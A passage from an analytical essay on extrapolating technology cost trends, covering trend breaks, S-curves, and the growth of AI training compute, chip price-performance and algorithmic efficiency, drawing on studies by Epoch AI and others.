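That threshold applies only if we chose the date before looking at the data. Someone who finds a break by eye has in effect tried every date and kept the most striking one. In a 20-year record with 14 possible dates, 14 independent tests would find at least one false break about half the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate of false breaks is lower, but it is still several times 5%. Bringing it back to 5% requires raising the threshold for z to roughly 3, which disks only just pass.

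This caution makes the test slow. At a volatility of 0.32, a slowdown as severe as the one in disks takes about three years to pass the ordinary threshold and seven to pass the higher one. By then, a buyer who relied on the old trend would have spent most of a decade planning with it.

Adding breaks can also leave a very short last segment. A forecast from the two yearly changes after sequencing's second break would have m = 2. At a ten-year horizon, τ + τ²/m is then 60, compared with 18 for the full record. The range may still be narrower if volatility within the segment is much lower, but two changes are far too few to estimate volatility.

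### The choice of window

Even without a formal break, the drift depends on how far back the forecaster looks. The table shows what three forecasts based on NHGRI's figures would have predicted. The outcomes assume that costs fell steadily between the dates given earlier.

| Forecast made | Years of data used | Estimated drift | Forecast fall over ten years | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | 6 | −0.43 | About 70-fold | About 7,000-fold |
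| October 2011 | 10 | −0.93 | About 11,000-fold | About 14-fold |
| October 2011 | 4 | −1.71 | About 25 million-fold | About 14-fold |

The forecast made in 2007 was about a hundred times too cautious. The one made in 2011 was hundreds of times too optimistic when fitted to the long window, and nearly two million times too optimistic when fitted to the short one. The short window's more recent data looked more relevant in 2011, but they covered only a burst of progress that was about to end.

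Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows generally work better. As they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 changes, forecast errors shrank about as much as they should if drift and volatility were constant. Windows of up to 35 changes gave similar results, but only five technologies had enough data for that test.

Estimates of how fast costs fall can differ even when they draw on decades of data. A blog post, *Infomation Age 2.0* (2011), relayed disk prices of $100,000 per gigabyte in 1980 and 7 cents in 2009, and said that the space a dollar buys had doubled about every 14 months. The two prices themselves imply a doubling every 17 months. Over ten years, doubling every 14 months means a 380-fold fall in price, while doubling every 17 months means a 130-fold fall. Both rates came from almost thirty years of data, and both greatly overestimated how far prices would fall in the following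 decade.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential

A technology may also slow down gradually as it approaches a limit. The usual model is the logistic curve, an S-curve whose performance P rises towards a ceiling L:

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date at which performance reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so P is very nearly L·e^(k(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth.

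When performance is at 1% of the ceiling, the S-curve is 1% below the exponential, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below. Nobody could notice a 10% gap in a series like the one for transistors, where yearly changes routinely differ from the average by 20% or more.

The exponential and the S-curve then diverge quickly. If performance starts out doubling every two years, it takes 6.3 years to rise from 10% of the ceiling to 50%, at which point the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve. After another 6.3 years, performance is at 90% of the ceiling and the exponential is ten times as high.

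Early data can't determine the ceiling either, so an S-curve fitted too soon can have almost any ceiling. L and t₀ affect the early curve only through the product L·e^(−k·t₀), so a ceiling ten times higher gives the same early curve if the halfway date is 6.6 years later.

According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, S-curves are compatible with the history of many technologies, including transistors. But this is weak evidence for an S-curve when an exponential fits the same data almost as well. An S-curve fitted to one design also doesn't show when a successor will arrive. Flat flash memory cells reached a limit, for example, but stacked cells kept the price of storage falling.

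A known physical limit is more useful than a fitted one. If engineers know the smallest magnetic grain that holds its direction, they can roughly estimate the maximum density of ordinary disks without extending a curve. The forecast still depends on whether and when another method can exceed that limit.

### When breaks matter most

Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes break and point to several clear examples in their data, but they argue that such breaks are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast." Their hindcasts support this for the technologies as a group, since the forecast errors include the effect of any breaks in the data.

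Disks and sequencing show that a forecast can still fail badly for a single technology, and the risk is greatest for technologies whose costs fall fastest. If the drift halves just after we make a ten-year forecast, polyester fibre ends up costing 1.8 times the forecast, and transistors 12 times.

The trends in this group also had fewer chances to break than the number of series suggests. Many of the chemical series stop around 1972, when the book they come from was published, just before the 1973 oil shock raised the cost of petrochemicals. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) gives 2013 as the last year for any series, so the data leave out most of the slowdown in disks and chips.

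The hindcasts also leave out the technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped for lack of improvement, although a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which those would be. Nuclear power was one of them, and for several decades experts forecast its cost at about a third of the actual figure. Including such cases would probably have made the hindcasts less accurate.

Forecasters can guard against a first break in the trend by using other technologies to estimate volatility. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the size of the drift. For disks, this gives a K of 0.46 instead of 0.32, which widens the simple ten-year range to between 10-fold and 11,000-fold. That range would have covered the fall from 2007 to 2017, but a forecast made in 2009 would still have missed.

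## What cost curves imply for extrapolating AI compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A developer can increase it by buying more chips even if chips never get cheaper, yet forecasters often extrapolate its growth as they would a falling cost. *Trends in AI*, a set of charts that the research organization Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the growth for frontier language models, the largest of their time, at 5-fold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, improves much more slowly and accounts for only a small part of that growth.

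### Spending, price-performance and running time

We can write training compute as

C = H · π · u · T

where H is the dollars' worth of chips in the run, π is their price-performance, u is the fraction of their top speed that the run achieves, and T is how long it lasts. If each part grows by a constant factor every year, C grows by the product of those factors.

Epoch AI measured a similar split for the ten largest models at each date since 2018. Training compute grew 4.17-fold a year, while the speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the running time 1.53-fold. The product of the three factors is somewhat lower than 4.17 because many models lack a figure for one of them. The fraction u rose only about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with data, so the example below leaves it out.

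Price-performance has improved less than chip speed because faster chips also cost more. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 of 2016 at about 5.5 times the price, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold. The other factors must then grow about 3.6-fold (5/1.4) combined. If running time grows 1.53-fold, spending on chips has to grow 2.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, price-performance accounts for 21% of the growth, running time for 26% and spending for 53%. The table shows what happens if running time stops growing and spending then levels off too.

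| What still grows | Yearly growth of compute | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, running time and price-performance | 5-fold | 5 months | 3,100-fold |
| Spending and price-performance | 3.3-fold | 7 months | 370-fold |
| Price-performance only | 1.4-fold | 25 months | 5.4-fold |

The 3.6-fold figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gave an earlier estimate of 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Both rates are far too high to continue for long. At 3.5-fold a year, costs rise more than 500-fold in five years.

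Running time will probably stop growing first. A developer that starts a run earlier gets more time but has to use older chips and a smaller budget. If the compute available per month grows exponentially at a rate g, a run of length T that must end on a fixed date uses total compute proportional to T·e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g. In the example, g is ln(3.3), or about 1.2 a year, so the best length is ten months. Improvements in training methods also favor starting later, which makes the best length shorter still. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects the longest runs to reach it around 2027.

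When spending levels off, growth in the total stock of compute slows more gradually than the table suggests, because companies keep the chips they already have. Suppose an industry's spending grows 1.7-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, so its stock of compute grows 2.4-fold. If spending then stays flat and no chips retire, the stock grows 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, with growth continuing to fall toward 1.4-fold. A forecaster could easily mistake the first of those years for an ordinary slow year.

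### How fast AI chips are getting cheaper

For its newest estimate, Epoch AI took the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided their combined performance by their combined inflation-adjusted price. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. The cost of a given level of performance therefore fell by 33% a year, a drift of −0.40. This is between the long-run drift for transistors (−0.50) and the drift in Intel's account of its own costs (−0.18).

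Price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because progress was so uneven, the estimated rate depends on the method. Epoch fitted a line through all twelve quarters and got 49% a year. The random walk described earlier uses only the first and last quarters, between which performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. Over ten years, 40% a year gives a 29-fold improvement and 49% gives 54-fold. With so short a record, most of the error in a ten-year forecast would come from not knowing the drift.

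Longer records give similar or lower rates. The 37-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300 is also about 49% a year. Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. In older data, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years for GPUs in general (33% a year) and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning (40% a year).

The number format can change these rates considerably. A chip can do more operations per second if it stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32, though with less precision. In Epoch AI's hardware data, top speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rose 7-fold, or 37% a year, between the P100 of June 2016 and the H100 of September 2022. Top speed in 16-bit arithmetic rose 52-fold, or 88% a year, because the H100 has special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers in that format. A developer who moved from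 the P100 to the H100 and also switched from 32 to 16 bits gained about 100-fold in top speed.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed throughout, which keeps the series consistent but leaves out much of what AI developers gained. The 49% estimate instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations at half the precision counts as no better. This suits a forecast because developers can halve precision only a few times. Four halvings take 16 bits down to one, and training would probably fail before that. But the measure understates progress for a developer who can already train just as well in 8 bits.

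Part of the improvement in AI chips comes from specializing their circuits for one kind of work. These gains may be limited, as Moore in 1975 expected the gains from clever design to be. Once designers have specialized the circuits, further gains depend more on manufacturing, where costs have fallen more slowly.

All these figures are also theoretical top speeds. In practice, running a model often depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

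### Purchase prices and rents

The 49% figure uses the purchase price of the chip, excluding the server, and assumes that the price of most chips stays the same for as long as they sell. It also mixes Nvidia's prices, which include its profit margin, with Epoch AI's figures for Google's and Amazon's chips, which are roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. If buyers had moved a tenth of that quarter's spending from the GB300 to the TPU, average performance per dollar would have risen by about 15% without any new technology.

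Many AI companies rent their chips, and rents have recently risen. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar of rent therefore bought 28% less computing on the same chip after five months. But the H100's purchase price had drifted down, according to Epoch, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

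Demand for compute grew faster than supply and the memory shortage made new servers more expensive, which kept H100 rents from falling sharply. Before late 2025, most people in the market had expected such a fall as the better Blackwell chips arrived. As with DRAM, a price driven by scarcity reveals little about the long-run cost of production. But it determines how much compute a company can afford this year, so a forecast of next year's training runs should use rents, while one for 2035 should rely more on manufacturing costs.

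### OpenAI's trend of 2018

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported a much faster trend in an OpenAI post widely known as "AI and Compute" and now titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. The post found that, among well-known AI systems from 2012 to 2017, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing 300,000-fold in all. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the post's original comparison with Moore's law, which would have given only a 12-fold increase at a doubling every 18 months.

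OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could continue for several more years, partly because of "the precedent for exponential trends in computing", but it warned that cost would eventually limit the number of chips. OpenAI judged that absolute limits were far away, because the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars at the time, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

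If compute grows tenfold a year and price-performance grows 1.4-fold, other factors must supply the remaining 7-fold growth each year. If all of that comes from spending, the hardware bill for a single run rises from $5 million to $1 trillion in about six years. If runs also get 1.53 times longer each year, it takes about eight. On this trend, a single run would have used up the world's hardware budget sometime between 2024 and 2026.

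By OpenAI's figures, training AlphaGo Zero, the October 2017 Go-playing program at the top of its chart, took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Extending the trend from there, with compute doubling every 3.4 months, gives 2.6 × 10³¹ by July 2025, which is about 50,000 times too high. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for the Grok 4 model that xAI released that month, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

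Some of the error comes from the choice of data. Epoch AI leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero because they used most of their compute to simulate games, and including just these two makes compute growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Without them, Epoch revised its growth estimate to 4- to 5-fold a year. It also saw growth slow once training runs passed about 10²² operations, perhaps because developers then needed large dedicated clusters, though it isn't confident in that explanation. Across AI models since 2010, Epoch finds growth of 4.4-fold a year, mostly from higher spending. The current rate is 5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold.

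### GPT-5 and the meaning of the trend

Even the revised trend doesn't describe every leading model. OpenAI had raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered version of GPT, its main series of language models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text) to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took fewer operations to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

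The explanation is that developers changed how they train models. They follow pre-training with post-training, which teaches the model to do particular kinds of task well, and they used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to train models to reason through problems, which made extra post-training so useful that it could replace about 90% of the pre-training. In Epoch's rough illustration, $20 million of pre-training with $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pre-training with $2 million of the old post-training. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something quickly, and the new methods were hard to apply to a very large model.

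This saving can't keep training runs small for long. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute matches it in eight months, and any further increase then takes as much compute as enlarging the whole run. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. By May 2026, Epoch still had little data on closed models trained after early 2025, so the latest part of the 5-fold trend is uncertain.

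The trend also follows the models with the most compute, which aren't always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute, while growth of 5-fold a year would have led to 56 times as much. The figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's research spending on compute, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller.

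### Forecasts and the limits they name

Epoch AI expects the main trends to continue through 2030. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023 and slower than the compute used in the largest training runs. A developer's compute can grow faster than the industry's only if it takes a larger share of the world's chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the near future of AI, projects that global compute will grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027 and the leading company's share 1.5-fold a year, so that company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

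AI labs can't hold more than 100% of the world's compute, so growth from a rising share must end too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows 4-fold a year while the world's stock grows 3-fold, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five.

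After that they can grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep growing 4-fold a year while price-performance improves 1.4-fold, the industry would have to raise its investment 2.9-fold a year. Investment would then go from $1 trillion in 2027 to $23 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of current annual world GDP. Epoch concludes that growth has to slow unless AI greatly speeds up the economy, but it doesn't expect progress to stop, because a flat budget still adds to the stock of chips.

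Physical supply could slow growth sooner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, their hardware cost every year, and their power demand every 13 months. If those trends continue, according to a summary republished by Human Progress, the largest machine in 2030 will cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need 9 gigawatts. The largest data centres in 2026 are approaching one gigawatt, and one that size takes about two years to build. A company that wants 9 gigawatts at one site in 2030 therefore has to commit to it by about 2028, before it knows how well the models of 2029 will sell.

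Chip supply depends on several products. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the 2025 bottlenecks as high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, rather than the processors themselves. In 2026, SemiAnalysis also reported tight supply of TSMC's most advanced processors and ordinary memory. By around March, customers had booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' investment that year at nearly $700 billion and found that this was still too little to meet demand.

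Axios calls the rise in spending a case of Jevons paradox, in which people spend more on a resource as it becomes cheaper to use. This requires demand to grow by more than 1% for each 1% fall in price. But demand for AI compute also grew because the models got better, and it kept growing while rental prices were rising, so cheaper computing can't fully explain the rise in spending.

Capital looks like a looser constraint for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and infers that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But this is only one company, and its revenue grew more than fivefold in the following months. Lenders might be less willing after a year of disappointing sales. By November 2026, Epoch put annual growth in compute spending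 at 4-fold for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI.

### Whether belief in the trend drives the spending

AI developers depend on other firms much as chipmakers do. The chip supplier, the data-centre builder and the lender all commit money long before the developer trains the model. Published trend lines could help these firms agree on how much to build, and so could scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's performance improves with training compute. If these forecasts cause the investment that makes them come true, AI scaling is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy.

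In a related argument, SemiAnalysis calls the rental market self-reinforcing. Cloud companies see prices rising and buy hardware before it gets more expensive, which makes it scarcer. This is close to Merton's bank run, since expecting a shortage helps to cause one. But buyers can act this way without believing in scaling laws, and the result is higher compute prices as well as more orders.

In the financing of Anthropic's data centres, contracts and guarantees largely replaced a shared forecast as a way to coordinate investment. Anthropic signed a five-year lease for the chips, and lenders put up $34.5 billion to buy them. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders wanted 8.5% interest on the remaining $4.5 billion, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt, though that portion would also be repaid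 last. They still had to believe in Anthropic's future sales to some extent. The arrangement resembles Lécuyer's account of Intel, whose orders gave suppliers a reason to keep up whether or not they trusted Moore's law.

The published trends give little support to the strong version of the claim. The tenfold yearly growth that OpenAI reported was widely known from 2018, but growth over the following years was about half that. OpenAI also abandoned its 100-fold step between versions of GPT once it found a cheaper way to improve the model. A weaker version could still be true, in which trend lines make investors more willing to fund large data centres but don't fix the rate of growth. To test it, we would need to know whether companies changed their building plans before or after a published trend changed. With the chip roadmaps, the plans may have changed first.

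## What cost curves imply for extrapolating algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. It can be plotted as a cost curve with operations in place of dollars. If a new method needs a third of the operations an old one did, a developer can get the same result with a third of the chips, or use the same chips to get a result that used to take three times as many. Researchers therefore multiply training compute by the efficiency gain and call the product effective compute.

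If training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If efficiency grows 20-fold, effective compute grows 100-fold. Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than the gap between 3-fold and 20-fold, so a forecaster knows much less about algorithmic progress than about the price of chips.

### Fixed scores and fitted models

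The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a score and track the least compute anyone needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the score of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 developers could match it with 1/44 of the compute, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown warned that 44-fold could be a large underestimate, because a fixed score doesn't measure new abilities. A task that was impossible in practice in 2012 might have needed an astronomical amount of compute with 2012 methods.

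The other method fits one formula to many models at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives its simplest form as capability = A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. Nobody observes A directly, so researchers calculate it as whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. Any mistake about how much compute helps therefore makes the estimate of A wrong too.

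*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of this kind. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later calculation with updated data kept the central figure but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

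The 2024 formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

### Estimates from recent models

Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them to compare 179 models on one scale. They assumed that

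expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that had the same design and training data. Only twelve models were suitable, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama, and they gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

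Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small change in k changes the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 models alone give 4-fold a year, the Llama 3.1 models give 20-fold, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from every model with compute data instead of only twelve, the result dropped to 2.7-fold. This is probably too low, because later models have more compute and better methods, so the estimated effect of compute includes some of the improvement from methods.

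*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The required compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

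The individual lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest covers only seven months and six record-setting models, but it has 12% of the weight in the average. Without it, the weighted average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. MIRI expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

A larger study gives a much lower figure. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the benchmark scores of 809 models to their training compute, developer and release period. Methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last release periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year measured from midpoint to midpoint.

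| Data | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's score, 2012–19 | Least compute for a fixed score | 1.7-fold |
| 231 language models, 2012–23 | Fitted model | 2.7-fold |
| 179 models on a shared scale | Fitted model | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| 809 language models, 2022–25 | Fitted model | About 3.5-fold |
| Twelve score levels, 2023–25 | Least compute for a fixed score | 16- to 57-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

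Part of the gap comes from comparing typical models in one case and the most efficient ones in the other. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one developer's range, after allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The first model to reach a score is often a large one that its developer built to set a record. The later models that reach the same score with the least compute are the most efficient of many attempts, so the least compute needed would keep falling for a while even if the average method never improved. In the Mertens data, the least compute for a low fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small ones were included.

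Catching up is also easier than leading. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. The figures for the small model exclude the compute used to train the large one. This makes sense for estimating how soon other developers can match an existing model, which is what MIRI set out to measure. But a developer trying to build the most capable model in the world has no better model to copy, so a 20-fold catch-up rate is weak evidence of how fast the best models would improve on a fixed budget.

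A critic argued in the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused the high result. Excluding them gave a weighted average of 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Two other objections are harder to dismiss. Newer models may have seen the benchmark questions in training, or their developers may have tuned them for such tests. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

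Better training data probably explain some of the measured progress too. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are broadly similar. Between the two releases, developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and computer-generated text. But some studies that tried to exclude models trained with the help of other models still found rapid progress. Epoch AI guesses that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

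### Gains that grow with scale

All the estimates so far treat a better method as a fixed multiplier that helps small and large models equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without particular innovations. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, the innovations gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even with generous allowances for untested methods, the total stayed below 100-fold, whereas the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

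The missing gains may come from methods that help large models more than small ones. Before 2017 the standard design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. Its replacement, the transformer, compares all the pieces of a passage at once. In the experiments, the transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, but only 1/29 to reach a higher one.

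Suppose a model's error, above some minimum that no method can remove, is a·F^(−α) with the old design and a′·F^(−β) with the new one. To match a new model trained with compute F, the old design needs compute proportional to F^(β/α). The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

gain = constant × F^(β/α − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if α and β are equal, and it grows with model size if β is larger.

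Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the compute of 2023 and estimate that the transformer brought a 352-fold gain. A better split of compute between model size and training data brought another 3.7-fold gain, and the innovations that work equally well at any scale brought a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

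The measured rate of progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. If a series of modern transformers is trained with 4.1 times more compute each year, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year. Their advantage over an earlier kind of transformer stays constant at twofold, so the rate of progress from that baseline is zero. A forecaster could therefore correctly report rapid exponential progress over LSTMs even while developers were discovering nothing new.

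These results involve a very long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the 2023 comparison. Nobody has spent years working out how to train very large LSTMs, as researchers have with transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also looked for changes in the exponents and found almost none. But its models came from a period in which compute and methods improved together, so the fit could easily fail to separate their effects. The experiments are better suited to this question because they vary compute while holding the method fixed.

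### What happens if compute growth slows

Sahal showed that when production grows steadily, a time trend and an experience curve both fit the same cost data. Forecasters of algorithmic progress have the same problem, because training compute and the number of researchers have grown together over time. A time trend fits well whether progress came from a steady flow of ideas or from using a few ideas at ever larger scale.

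Suppose compute grows 5-fold a year and measured algorithmic progress is 3-fold a year. If spending then levels off and compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, from cheaper chips, the rate of algorithmic progress from then on depends on what drove the earlier progress.

| Source of past progress | Algorithmic progress after the slowdown | Growth of effective compute over five years |
|---|---|---|
| New methods that help at any scale | 3-fold a year | 1,300-fold |
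| Half new methods, half larger scale | 1.9-fold a year | 150-fold |
| Larger scale alone | 1.3-fold a year | 17-fold |

If nothing slowed, effective compute would grow about 760,000-fold. In the middle row, a tenfold rise in compute improves efficiency 2.2-fold without any new ideas. The gain of 63% a year over LSTMs implies nearly the same relationship, so the evidence reasonably, though not firmly, supports the middle row.

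The table also assumes that researchers would keep finding new methods at the same rate. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a member of a University of Chicago team describes the team's survey, which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Many ideas that improve small models don't work in large ones. If compute grew more slowly, researchers might not recognize an advance as important as the transformer, because its advantage would be small in the models they could train.

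On the other hand, developers may have found methods that favor large scale because their compute was growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises this possibility, which would make past progress a poor guide to a period of scarce compute. If compute budgets stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale. If no such methods exist, the limit could be severe. In the paper's extreme case, capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is compute. With A at 100 and T at 10, capability is 100. Improving the methods tenfold leaves capability at 100, while doubling compute raises it to 400.

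Mertens and colleagues found that the training compute of the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold between their first and last periods, enough to explain the whole improvement in the top score. They conclude that progress at the frontier could slow significantly if compute growth does. But Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that improvement, and better data are a likelier cause.

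### Prices per token and per task

The falling price of using a model is another measure of efficiency. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, so the cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens. The price per token can fall while the number of tokens rises. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven months after Qwen2.5-72B, performed better and took about a tenth of the compute to train. It cost a similar amount per token but was more expensive to run because it used many more tokens to reason through its answers.

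In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Some of this fall came from cheaper chips and some from competition. To remove the effect of competition, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms cut the price about 3-fold a year.

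This is close to the 2024 estimate for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the agreement as a reason to pool the two estimates, although it notes that the price estimate uses two benchmarks and a small set of open models over a short period. The two estimates also measure different things, since a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

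Meanwhile the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. On one test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per run. Customers who always want the best model therefore pay more than before, even though last year's performance now costs much less.

Across the whole market, prices have fallen more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 list prices to build a quality-adjusted index of the kind economists use for processors. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10 to 59%. The index tracks the general relationship between price and capability, whereas the faster estimates track the cheapest model at each level. Half the fall came in February and September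 2025, when several cheap new models entered the market. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, because all twelve intervals include zero. This is weak evidence that prices were stable, since Zhu measured the number of tokens each model uses only once, in mid-2026, and applied that number to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman estimate that task costs have fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in their study, so they can't confirm or refute that figure.

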